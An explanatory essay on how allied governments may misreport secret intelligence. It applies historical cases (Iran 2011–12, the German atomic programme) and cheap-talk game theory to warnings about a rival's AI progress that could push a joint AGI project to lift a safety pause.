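# Misreporting of private intelligence among allies, and warnings about a rival's AI progress

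## What makes an ally's warning about a rival's AI hard to judge?

Misreporting of private intelligence among allies means that one government gives another a false or incomplete account of something only the first can observe. The political scientist Walsh, in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007), counts dishonest sharing among the main obstacles to cooperation between intelligence services, because a government that trusts a bad report may even use force on the basis of it. In recent years governments have begun to warn one another about rivals' artificial intelligence programmes, above all China's, and the partner receiving the warning often cannot check it.

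### A scenario

Suppose five states run a joint AI project, an advanced AI programme in which some or all members can block major decisions. The project has paused training of its newest model for a safety check that has six months left, and all five members must agree to resume early. One member (the sender) tells the other four (the receivers) that its intelligence service has secret evidence of a breakout. A breakout means that a rival has reached, or is about to reach, an AI capability that would change the balance of power. The sender asks the receivers to lift the check and speed up. Before the warning, the receivers put the chance of a breakout at one in ten. They have a written summary from the sender and a few days to answer.

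No such project exists, but published proposals contain most of its parts. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a coalition of nine founding states that would build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most matters alone, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which covers a government-led American project, suggests that resuming training after a pause might require a supermajority. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and raises the possibility of a veto for every major stakeholder, on the grounds that AI development of this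 kind could endanger everyone. Wherever such a threshold applies, a member that wants to remove a check has to persuade its partners, and secret intelligence is one of the few means it has of doing so.

### What the receivers cannot see

An ally that receives a warning usually can't see the evidence behind it. Intelligence services distinguish raw intelligence, which is the intercept, image or agent's report before anyone interprets it, from the finished assessment that analysts write from it. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* (2019), written for the US Congress, explains that partners mostly trade finished assessments because a judgement built on several sources reveals less about any one of them. Services share raw material when trust is high, or when an attack is so near that the danger to a source matters less.

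Trust among allies is highest in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on signals intelligence. In June 2026, the alliance warned that AI models capable of supercharging cyberattacks were months from public release, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away*. But a warning issued by all five members may not rest on independent sources. According to the Congressional Research Service, British and American intelligence work is so closely integrated that officials often do not know which of the two countries produced what they are reading.

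Secrecy also keeps the receivers from pooling what they have. States often share intelligence under originator control, which bars the recipient from using it or passing it on without the supplier's consent. In the scenario, a receiver with weak technical staff would need the sender's consent to show the summary to a more expert partner outside the project.

The second hidden thing is the sender's motive. In April 2026 a US State Department cable instructed diplomats to warn foreign governments about Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation. The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts* (2026) quotes the cable's stated purpose, which included laying "the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". American AI companies compete with the Chinese firms in the cable, so Washington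 had an interest in persuading its listeners whether or not the accusation was true. That motive is a reason to examine the warning more closely, but it doesn't prove the warning false. A rival can also allege a motive as easily as an ally can issue a warning. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against critical infrastructure, a Chinese spokeswoman replied, in The Standard's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China* (2026), that Britain had no evidence and wanted a pretext to suppress Chinese AI.

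The sender may also analyse the intelligence poorly, even when the evidence is real and the motive is honest. Walsh points out that intercepts mean little until someone interprets them, since people in conversation leave much of what they mean unsaid. Interpretation is harder still with AI, because a satellite image of a new data centre shows buildings and cooling plant but reveals little about what the model inside can do. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026) that many public accounts of a Chinese advantage mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole landscape. An honest analyst with a secret file can make all of these mistakes, and secrecy leaves fewer people able to correct them.

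### How a report can mislead

Walsh lists three ways a sender can cheat. It can alter or fabricate intelligence, withhold accurate intelligence that might lead the partner to a policy the sender dislikes, or overstate how accurate its sources are. Two other cases are selective reporting, where everything the sender passes on is true but the choice of items misleads, and honest error, where the sender believes its mistaken report. Any of these can make the rival look closer to a breakout, or further from one, than it is.

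| Kind | In the direction of alarm | In the direction of reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The sender invents an intercept in which the rival's engineers announce success | The sender invents an agent who describes a failed training run |
| Exaggeration | One second-hand agent becomes "several reliable sources" of a breakout | Thin evidence of delay becomes "firm evidence" |
| Selective reporting | The sender passes on three intercepts that suggest progress and keeps back five that suggest trouble | The sender passes on the five and keeps back the three |
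| Withholding | The sender learns that the rival has fallen behind and tells nobody | The sender learns that a breakout is close and tells nobody |
| Honest error | Analysts take a plan for a result | Analysts miss a hidden data centre |

Some kinds of misreporting are easier for a partner to catch than others. Someone may eventually expose a fabricated intercept, but selective reporting and withholding leave no forgery to find. An ally caught doing either can usually say, often truthfully, that it was protecting its sources.

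A falsehood can also start with an ally's source rather than the allied government. The source known as Curveball, an informant of the German foreign intelligence service, made up reports about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and those reports influenced the American decision to invade in 2003. The Congressional Research Service treats the case as a failure to vet a source, in which an otherwise trusted partner passed on the informant's fabrications. It pairs this case with that of a Jordanian-run agent who had supplied information that checked out, and who in December 2009 killed seven CIA officers with a suicide bomb at a base in Afghanistan. A government that checked only whether its ally was lying would have missed the danger in both cases.

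### Who gains from which report

An alarming warning helps a member that wants the joint project to move faster, whether because it fears coming second or because its home companies would win the contracts. It also helps a member that wants more money for the project. Forethought proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, paid for by the members and half housed in the United States, and frightened members would approve that spending more readily. A warning can also give the sender more control, because partners in an emergency tend to defer to whoever has the latest information, and the warning suggests that the sender has it.

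Some of these gains have nothing to do with the rival. Allies trade intelligence for other kinds of help. Walsh writes that after the Second World War Britain kept sharing much of its intelligence with the Americans partly because it hoped for help in other areas, including atomic weapons. A member of the project might similarly overstate its access to the rival's laboratories to seem more valuable to its partners.

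Some members of an alliance benefit from playing down a rival's progress. A member may want to keep the pause, perhaps because it fears the project's own model more than the rival's. A member whose influence consists mainly of its veto has a reason to avoid an emergency, because overriding the veto once will make it easier to override again. Other members may trade heavily with the rival or not want to pay for a crash programme. Such members seldom have to say anything untrue, because they can withhold what they know.

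These incentives have grown stronger as the pace of AI development has become a political question. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the lead of American companies over authoritarian rivals limits how far democracies can slow down. If that is right, an estimate of the rival's position directly affects decisions about safety, and whoever supplies the estimate can influence how much democracies slow down. Qian objects that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. When public benchmarks kept showing Chinese models months behind, the people she describes raised the possibility of a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. Secret intelligence would easily serve as evidence of such an advantage.

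An ally may play down a rival's AI progress in one message and stress it in another, depending on what it is asking for, so it would be a mistake to label it permanently as an alarmist or a soother. The American cable of April 2026 played down what distilled Chinese models can do, claiming that they only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) stressed that distillation brings "significantly shorter AI development timelines". Both claims can be true, but playing down the models suits a government that wants foreign customers to avoid them, while stressing faster development suits agencies that want companies to tighten their defences.

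### Talk, proof and cost

In game theory, bias is the gap between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver would want if both knew the same facts. Suppose both sides have seen all the intelligence, and the rival's model will be ready in twelve months. The receivers want the project's model ready in twelve months too, but the sender wants it in nine. The bias is three months, even though the two sides agree about the rival.

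The sender's written summary is cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and the receiver cannot check it. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, observe that a misinformed listener makes mistakes, and that where interests overlap those mistakes hurt the speaker too. For example, a sender whose false alarm pushes the project into releasing a dangerous model will also face that model's dangers. But Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that a sender who wants the same action whatever the facts can convey nothing by talk. This would apply to a member known to want the check lifted in all circumstances.

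When allies' interests only partly align, the receivers of a warning can't correct for the sender's bias by adding a fixed number of months, because the sender can subtract that number in advance. Suppose the rival is twelve months from an AI milestone and the sender wants its partners to plan for nine. It says nine, but the receivers know about the three-month bias and add it back. The sender foresees this and says six. If they learn to add six, it says three. The exchange never reaches an equilibrium, a pattern of reporting and belief in which no party gains by changing only its own behaviour. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in a stable pattern, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. If the only possible reports are "within the year" and "later", a sender who believes the answer is "later" may say so, because "within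 the year" could make its partners plan for an earlier date than it wants.

A sender can also back its warning with verifiable evidence or a costly signal. Verifiable evidence is material that the sender can show or hide but cannot fake without detection, such as an image of a site that a partner's own satellite can photograph again. A costly signal is an act with a large enough downside that a sender without real evidence would not choose it. If the sender spends its own money on faster training, that proves little, because a member that wants speed would do so anyway. Partners learn more if the sender gives up a contract or a voting right that it would badly miss if the alarm proved false.

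### What a report does to the odds

The likelihood ratio determines how much a warning changes a careful receiver's odds. It is how many times more probable the warning is if the alarm is true than if it is false. In the scenario, the receivers begin at one chance in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose this sender would issue its warning in 90% of the cases where a breakout is real and in 10% of the cases where it is not. The ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9. Multiplying the starting odds by 9 gives 9 to 9, an even chance.

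Consider a sender that is right nine times out of ten, whether or not the rival has made a breakout. If 10 out of 100 situations contain a real breakout, the sender warns its allies in 9 of them. It also warns them in 9 of the 90 situations without one, so half of its 18 warnings are true. A warning therefore raises the allies' estimate of a breakout from 10% to only 50%, because breakouts are rare. If the sender were equally likely to warn with or without a breakout, the estimate would stay at 10%.

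The 10% figure for false warnings covers invention, exaggeration and honest mistakes. An honest ally with careless analysts can therefore have the same ratio as a skilled ally that has something to gain from misreporting. A receiver that only wants to set its odds does not need to know which kind of ally it has, but one that wants to improve the ratio does, because better analysts will not stop an ally from misreporting on purpose.

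Silence from the same sender should also change the receivers' estimate. The sender would stay quiet in 10% of the cases with a breakout and 90% of those without, so the odds of a breakout fall from 1:9 to 1:81, a chance of little more than 1%. A member that wants to protect the pause can exploit this by withholding a warning, because the more faithfully it has warned in the past, the more its partners will relax when it says nothing.

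The receivers therefore face two questions. The first is when they can believe the sender, meaning that its warning is much more likely if there is a breakout than if there isn't. The second is how far they should discount its warning before deciding about the safety check, since the sender stands to gain if they believe it.

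## Do allies mislead one another about rivals, and why?

*To Disclose or Deceive?* (Haas and Yarhi-Milo, 2021) offers a theory of how governments choose between telling an ally everything about a secret plan and deceiving it. The theory covers what a state tells a friendly state about its own plans to use force, rather than what it says about a rival, but the two situations are similar. In both, only the sender can see the facts, and the partner's decision to help may depend on what the sender reveals.

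### Four ways to treat a partner

The theory ranks the sender's options by how truthful they are. The sender's choice depends on whether it needs the partner's military capabilities, whether it expects the partner's support, and how much harm it expects if the partner discovers a deception. Walsh (2021), in *Article Review 152*, explains how these factors combine.

| Strategy | What the partner hears | When the theory expects it | Case |
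|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The whole plan | The partner is useful and likely to help, and deceiving it would be expensive | France and Israel before the attack on Egypt in 1956 |
| Compartmentalization | Part of the truth, enough to prevent a surprise | The partner can add little, and deceiving it would be expensive | Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 |
| Concealment | Nothing about the key facts | The partner can add little, and deceiving it would be cheap | Britain, France and Israel towards the United States in 1956 |
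| Lying | Something false | The partner is useful and shares the sender's aims, and deceiving it would be cheap | Israel towards the United States over Iran, 2011–2012 |

A sender can have reason to lie even to a capable partner that shares its aims, though this prediction may seem odd. Some invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose the partner's help in a strike is worth 100 to the sender, and the partner will join with a probability of 40% if the sender tells the truth and 70% if it exaggerates the danger. Lying then raises the expected value of the partner's help by 30. If the partner has a 50% chance of finding out and can impose a penalty of only 20, the expected penalty is 10, so the sender gains by lying. If the penalty is 80, the expected penalty is 40, so the sender does better to tell the truth.

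The gain from lying depends on the partner. If its forces are weak and its help is worth only 10, the same lie gains 3, which is less than even the smaller penalty. If it opposes the whole aim, a lie might raise the chance of its joining from 2% to 5%, and the gain is again 3. The partner worth deceiving is one that shares the aim but thinks force is unnecessary or too early, because the sender has to change the partner's mind only about the urgency. The two sides want the same outcome, but there is still a bias between them in the sense used earlier.

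In the theory, a sender acts on the harm it expects to suffer, which it can misjudge. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel hid their plan to attack Egypt from Washington. The United States then withheld financial support from Britain until it agreed to withdraw. The Syrian case went more smoothly. President George W. Bush had already rejected his vice president's proposal that American forces bomb the reactor, according to the Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*, and Israel destroyed it alone. Israel did not need American aircraft, but it had good reason not to surprise its protector. The theory predicts that a sender in that position will tell part of the truth.

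### Israel, the United States and Iran, 2011–2012

The case that Haas and Yarhi-Milo classify as lying deserves more attention because it involved a rival's progress towards a dangerous capability, and the ally sharing the intelligence wanted its partner to act sooner.

Israel and the United States both wanted to keep Iran from nuclear weapons, but they had different deadlines. In November 2011 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, said that within about nine months Iran's programme would enter a "zone of immunity", too well protected for an Israeli attack to stop it. The United States had heavier bombs and could wait longer. It also had troops in Iraq and Afghanistan and an election due in November 2012, and President Barack Obama preferred sanctions and talks.

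*Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman, 2018) uses interviews with former officials on both sides to reconstruct how Barak and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, led Washington to expect an Israeli attack without openly threatening one. In 2011 they ordered the armed forces and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to prepare for a possible strike within 15 days. American agencies detected pilots going on alert and reportedly saw Israeli aircraft enter Iranian airspace. In January 2012 Israel called off a joint exercise, and Barak refused to promise the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, two weeks' warning of an attack. By February Panetta spoke of a "strong likelihood" that Israel would strike before June.

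Much of this was true, including the preparations and the difference in deadlines. Panetta told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye". But nobody outside could establish whether Netanyahu and Barak meant to go through with the strike. Netanyahu later insisted that it "was not a bluff" and that he would have ordered it with a cabinet majority, as The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu was close to attacking Iran in 2012 despite Obama* reports. Barak's memoirs also say that Netanyahu nearly gave the order. However, a leader who had bluffed would be unlikely to admit it. Tamir Pardo, then head of the Mossad, had doubts throughout and thought he might have been among those being duped. An Israeli military analyst later revealed that some of the alerts were meant to make the Americans and Europeans press Iran harder.

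Sobelman concludes that if there was a deception, the secrecy around it made it impossible to prove. Calling the episode a lie therefore means judging what two men intended. I think there is another reason to be cautious, which is that a government can prepare seriously for a war it has not decided to fight.

Netanyahu's claim about Iran itself is easier to check. From the summer of 2012, Iran was converting much of its 20% enriched uranium into a powder unsuitable for a bomb, which kept its stock below the amount needed for one weapon. The Conversation's *How Israel's military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran* describes a leaked Israeli intelligence assessment that took this into account and weakened Netanyahu's public claim that the threat was imminent. A partner that had read the assessment would have been less alarmed than one that had only heard the speech.

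The campaign failed in its main purpose. Israel did not attack, and Obama neither attacked nor committed himself to attacking. American officials visited Israel every couple of weeks, partly because they thought it could not start a war while the vice president was on his way. They also told the Israeli public that Israel's own security chiefs opposed a strike. In September 2012 Barak privately told an Obama confidant that he no longer favoured one, and Netanyahu then moved the critical date to the following spring or summer. A simpler obstacle was that the United States could still destroy the sites after Israel no longer could, so it did not have to act by Israel's deadline.

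Israel did gain something from its pressure. William Burns, then the deputy secretary of state, told Sobelman that sanctions might have taken another year or so without it. American officials even repeated the threat of an Israeli attack to China, Russia, India and the Europeans, because it helped persuade them to join the sanctions. But the same pressure hastened the secret talks that led to the nuclear deal of 2015, which Netanyahu called a "historic mistake". The Arab Center Washington DC's *Israel and the US Are Fighting Iran Together* recalls that the United States did eventually join an Israeli attack on Iran, in 2025. That was 13 years later and under another president, so it is weak evidence about the earlier campaign.

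Walsh's objection to the theory starts from this failure. Haas and Yarhi-Milo explain which strategy a state picks but not whether it works, so a failed deception is not evidence for or against their theory. Yet a state presumably picks a strategy partly because it expects it to work. Haas and Yarhi-Milo accept this for concealment, which they think is hard against a partner with good intelligence services. In the invented example, the lie was worth telling because it raised the chance of help from 40% to 70%. If the partner can watch the sender's airfields or knows its politics well, the lie may barely raise that chance, and then even a lie that risks little isn't worth telling.

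### How common are lies between states?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks such lies are unusual, and writes in *Why Leaders Lie* that leaders tell them "much less often than one might think". One reason, according to American Diplomacy's 2011 review of the book, is that leaders have trouble getting away with them. States also judge one another by military capabilities more than by words, and capabilities are easier to check. Mearsheimer also thinks leaders lie to adversaries more than to allies, a view that the United States Studies Centre's *What Lies Beneath* finds well supported by history.

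The four cases above do not refute him, because only one involves a lie, and that one is disputed. A clearer counterexample comes from 1941, when Britain wanted the United States in the war. Winston Churchill authorised his intelligence agencies to pass the Americans a forged German letter and map showing plans to invade Central and South America. Roosevelt cited the map in a speech and asked Congress to repeal the Neutrality Act. Colgate University's *We expect countries to share false information with enemies* recounts the episode, drawing on the work of the political scientist Danielle Lupton. The forgery fits the theory's description of a likely lie fairly well, since Britain badly needed American power and the two governments already shared an enemy. Walsh also cites the American exaggeration of Iraq's weapons programmes before 2003.

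A few examples cannot establish how often allies lie to one another, and historians can count only the lies that somebody uncovered. Mearsheimer's claim also covers only lies, so it does not include governments that conceal true reports or share them selectively. His reasons for expecting few lies are weakest for reports about work inside a laboratory, where a government with the only source is less likely to be caught.

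### The German atomic programme

The closest historical parallel to a warning about a rival's AI is the Allied effort to find out whether Nazi Germany was building an atomic bomb. The people who raised the misleading alarm were mostly honest, and the hard question is about the reassuring intelligence that followed.

In the summer of 1942 American scientists believed that Germany was six months to three years ahead of them. The historian Houghton, in a 2013 doctoral dissertation, shows why this was reasonable at the time. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists. It had uranium from Czechoslovakia and Belgium, and in Norway it had captured Europe's only working plant for heavy water, which is useful in reactors. A second-hand report from Switzerland claimed that German scientists had started a chain reaction. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the research in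 Chicago, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943. He had no access to secret intelligence and was reasoning from what the Americans knew. He also wanted the American programme to go faster.

That same month the German uranium committee decided that separating uranium isotopes was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors. Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with perhaps 200 or 300 million on rockets.

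The British were better placed to assess the German bomb programme. From 1940 they kept a list of the German scientists a bomb would require, read German journals obtained through neutral countries, and searched university timetables to see who was still teaching. They also had a source inside Germany, Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. They found capable scientists and plenty of raw material, but no sign of the huge industrial effort needed to build a bomb. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the programme was making no real progress, and they told the Americans.

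General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was not satisfied. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, agreeing that a German atomic weapon was unlikely but adding that while contrary possibilities remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He had some evidence to the contrary. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had just reached America, and Bohr later recalled that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression in 1941 that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

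Groves wanted to see for himself, so he sent soldiers and scientists into Europe behind the Allied armies, in what became known as the Alsos Mission. Ferreiro (2022) describes how they gathered clues in France about German installations, scientists and equipment. They questioned physicists, seized papers and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems not to have accepted this until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and their materials.

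### Withheld, disbelieved or irrelevant?

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that Britain had reassuring news in 1942 and failed to share it. That summer, three German physicists visiting the Norwegian plant secretly told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. The British also had a detailed report from Rosbaud. The article argues that the atomic age might never have begun if Britain had passed on all this intelligence.

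The dates make this hard to accept in full. Groves was discussing the British conclusion by 17 January 1944, so London cannot have kept back its finished assessment for long. It may well have kept back some of the raw reports of 1942, but the British did not act as if they knew there was no danger. They sent commandos against the heavy water plant in November 1942 and again in February 1943, and most of the first party died. American pressure for an attack may explain some of the British effort, but the raids risked a lot if Britain had already dismissed the threat. Military History Now also concedes that many in American intelligence suspected a German plot to lull the Allies, which suggests that earlier sharing would not have settled much.

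The evidence for disbelief is stronger, at least in Groves's case. The British reported finding no serious German project, and Groves worried that their agents might have missed one. He did not accuse them of misleading him. Suppose he had begun by thinking there was a 50% chance that Germany had a serious project. If British intelligence would have missed a real project 20% of the time, and would have found nothing in 95% of the cases where none existed, its report would cut that chance to about 17%. That is a large drop, but a one-in-six chance of a serious German bomb project would still have been more than enough reason for Groves to continue his own.

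Groves also had his own reasons to doubt the report. The possibility of a German bomb justified almost anything his project asked for. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of Houghton's later book, notes that he had built his own system for collecting intelligence inside the bomb programme, so he was not a neutral judge of it either. Haas and Yarhi-Milo look for the motive to deceive in the sender, but here the receiver had an interest in what it believed, which an honest sender could do little to change.

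The Americans also withheld information, though they were the side receiving the reassurance. According to Houghton, Groves meant to take what he could from British intelligence and send back only what would keep it coming. The Americans planned Alsos without the British, who learned of it when Goudsmit arrived in London. The British briefly considered a rival mission, then asked to join as junior partners. The Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* points out that Alsos did more than the earlier scientific intelligence to settle the question of Germany's nuclear progress.

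By then the answer mattered less to the people in charge. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that fear of a German bomb was fading in 1943 as the war turned against Germany. In February 1944, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he described the race in the past tense. The project did not slow down. Its leaders were thinking about Japan, and some of them about the Soviet Union.

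Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, heard this from Groves himself. Four decades later, in *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler, and he was already coming to think that if the Americans needed this long, the Germans could not be close. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes a later recollection in which he said that the Germans had in fact abandoned the project "a long time before".

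Rotblat's departure shows how slowly the news travelled. British intelligence had reached its conclusion about a year earlier, yet a member of Britain's delegation did not know. His departure is weaker evidence that earlier news would have stopped the bomb, because he was the only scientist to leave over it. He remembered that some colleagues wanted to see whether the theory worked, others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. The others had little chance to hear his argument, because the laboratory's intelligence chief forbade him to discuss why he was going. He and James Chadwick, a senior British physicist there, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

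## When can an unsupported warning carry information?

Britain gave Groves its conclusion that Germany had no serious bomb project, and he had few ways to test it. This was close to what economists call cheap talk. In 1982 Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information such talk can convey when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things. Their model needs only a little arithmetic and applies easily to a warning about a rival's AI.

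### Why exact reports fail and rough ones survive

In the model, a number from 0 (nowhere near) to 1 (imminent) describes how close the rival is to a breakout. The sender knows this number, but the receivers know only that every value is equally likely, so without a report their best guess is 0.5. After hearing the report, they choose how strongly to respond, from 0, which keeps the whole safety check, to 1, which gives up everything for speed.

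The receivers want their response to equal the rival's closeness, and the sender wants it to be higher by an amount b, its bias. If the rival's closeness is 0.40 and b is 0.05, the receivers want a response of 0.40 and the sender wants 0.45. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. Both sides know b. Both also want a stronger response to a closer rival, and talk would be useless without that shared preference.

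Exact figures can't be trusted here, for the same reason as the padded months in the earlier example. If the receivers believed them, a sender that saw 0.40 would report 0.45. A lecturer in a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare course gives the example of an adviser who favours intervening in foreign conflicts. Instead of citing this preference, the adviser always says that the particular conflict is very serious.

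A rough report can remain informative because it leaves no room for a small exaggeration. Suppose the sender can say only "low" or "high", with a cut-off between them, and the receivers respond to each word with the midpoint of its range. The sender will use the words honestly only if it is indifferent between them when the rival is exactly at the cut-off, so the response it wants there must lie halfway between the two available responses. This puts the cut-off at 1/2 − 2b, or 0.40 when b is 0.05. The receivers then respond to "low" with 0.20 and to "high" with 0.70. When the rival is at 0.40, the sender wants a response of 0.45, which is halfway between the two. When the rival is at 0.35, the sender wants 0.40, which is closer to 0.20 than to 0.70, so it truthfully says "low".

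The same reasoning limits how many different reports there can be. The halfway point between any two neighbouring responses is b above the cut-off. The lower response cannot be above the cut-off, because receivers who choose it know that the rival is below the cut-off. The halfway point is therefore at least b above the lower response, so the two responses are at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of responses that far apart fit between 0 and 1, so the sender cannot convey a precise figure, however good its intelligence. Crawford and Sobel proved this for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

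### What a small bias does to the report

When all values are equally likely, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it, which is 0.2 when b is 0.05. At most three ranges fit, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. With four, the added widths alone would total 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the scale's full length of 1. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the general thresholds, which allow at most three ranges for any bias from 1/24 up to 1/12.

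A sender biased towards reassurance wants a response 0.05 lower than the receivers do. Its ranges are the mirror image.

| Report | Sender biased towards alarm: closeness | Response | Sender biased towards reassurance: closeness | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Middle" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

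An alarmist's most serious warning is its least precise. "High" covers every rival from one about halfway to a breakout to one on the point of it. The range has to be this wide so that the sender isn't tempted to exaggerate when the rival is less advanced. A sender at 0.45 wants a response of 0.50 and would exaggerate a little if it could, but "high" would produce a response of 0.73, so it reports "middle". If the sender added a phrase such as "extremely high" for emergencies, it would also want to use it at 0.6, and the phrase would no longer identify an emergency. An alarmist with evidence of an imminent breakout therefore cannot report it in words that its partners should take literally. The same warning from a partner known for playing down the rival's progress would place the rival above 0.87.

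This pattern may not hold if intelligence is expensive to collect. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) models a sender that chooses what information to pay for, and finds that a sender biased upwards can then be more precise in its higher reports.

The receivers learn a good deal even from vague alarms. Their average squared error is 0.083 with no report and about 0.016 with the three ranges, a reduction of roughly four fifths. This benefit shrinks as the bias grows. At b = 0.1 only two ranges are possible, with the cut-off at 0.30, and the remaining error is 0.031. At b = 0.2 the cut-off is 0.10 and the error is 0.061. At b = 0.25 the lower range disappears, and from there on the receivers learn nothing.

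The sender does not gain from its bias here. The average response is 0.5, the same as if the receivers saw the facts themselves. If the sender could only tell the truth, its average loss would be b squared, or 0.0025. With the three ranges, its loss is about 0.018, because its partners' poor information also hurts it. An ally with a small bias would therefore be better off if it could not exaggerate.

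*Has the Cyber Warfare Threat been Overstated?*, in the Journal of Information Warfare, applies the model to a lobbyist who knows more about cyber threats than the government does. It concludes that the two can reach a common view of the threat, but that the lobbyist's bias makes some loss of information hard to avoid. The argument is theoretical and does not measure actual exaggeration. It also only partly supports the popular suspicion that the threat is overstated, because a government that behaves as the model assumes ends up with a less precise estimate of the threat, but not one that is too high on average.

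### When nobody listens

The three-range pattern is the best the two sides can do with b at 0.05, but they could also settle on an equilibrium with two ranges, or with none. In an uninformative equilibrium, which economists call babbling, the receivers ignore every report. The sender then has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the receivers are right to ignore them. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that this can happen even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

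With quadratic losses, both sides prefer the most informative pattern, and Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect that pattern. Wolitzky describes later work that gives this expectation some formal support. If higher reports go with a closer rival and a stronger response, only the most informative pattern survives when there is even a tiny chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver simply trusting, or when the sender slightly dislikes lying. Expecting the most informative pattern is reasonable for allies with a common vocabulary and a history of using it, but less so for a new joint AI project, whose members may not agree on what "close to a breakout" means.

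### When the partners can only say yes or no

In the joint project scenario, the receivers can only lift the safety check and accelerate, or keep it. They cannot choose a response in between, such as 0.73. Suppose their gain from accelerating is the rival's closeness minus a threshold, r, of 0.6. They then gain 0.2 by accelerating when closeness is 0.8 and lose 0.1 when it is 0.5, so they want to accelerate only if closeness is above r. The sender's gain is calculated the same way, but with a lower threshold, s. If the receivers hear nothing from the sender, they expect a closeness of 0.5 and keep the check.

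The sender wants acceleration whenever closeness is above s, so it always raises the alarm then. Receivers who hear the alarm know that closeness is between s and 1, so they expect the midpoint, (1 + s)/2. The alarm persuades them to accelerate only if this midpoint is at least r.

The receivers lift the check if s is 0.3, which puts the midpoint at 0.65, but keep it if s is 0.1, which puts the midpoint at 0.55. A sender with s at 0.1 may have excellent intelligence, and both sides would want to accelerate if the rival were at 0.9. But the receivers ignore this sender's warning because it would give the same warning if the rival were at 0.15. The sender would do better to promise to warn only above 0.2, since the receivers would act on such warnings. However, the promise isn't binding, and the sender would be tempted to break it at 0.15.

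Receivers who believe the first sender still make many decisions they would regret. The sender raises the alarm 70% of the time, and in 43% of those cases the rival is between 0.3 and 0.6, where the receivers would have kept the check had they known. Believing the sender is still better than ignoring it, because the gains in the other cases are larger than these losses. The receivers gain 0.035 on average, compared with zero if they ignore the sender and 0.08 if they could see the facts themselves.

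The sender gets the decision it wants every time. In a Stanford lecture on cheap talk, Kevin Smith concludes more generally that a sender can distort the receiver's action when the receiver's choices are limited, but not when the receiver can choose any response. Partners with only two options cannot reduce their response slightly to correct for a slightly exaggerated warning. A biased member would have less influence over a project that could shorten the check by a month or two than over one that must either keep the check or lift it.

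A sender that wants acceleration regardless of the facts has a threshold of 0. It always raises the alarm, so the alarm leaves the receivers' belief unchanged at 0.5. More sophisticated wording would not help, because this sender would always use any phrase that moved the receivers. Sobel makes the same point about job applicants, who would all claim whatever brings the highest wage, so employers pay them all the same.

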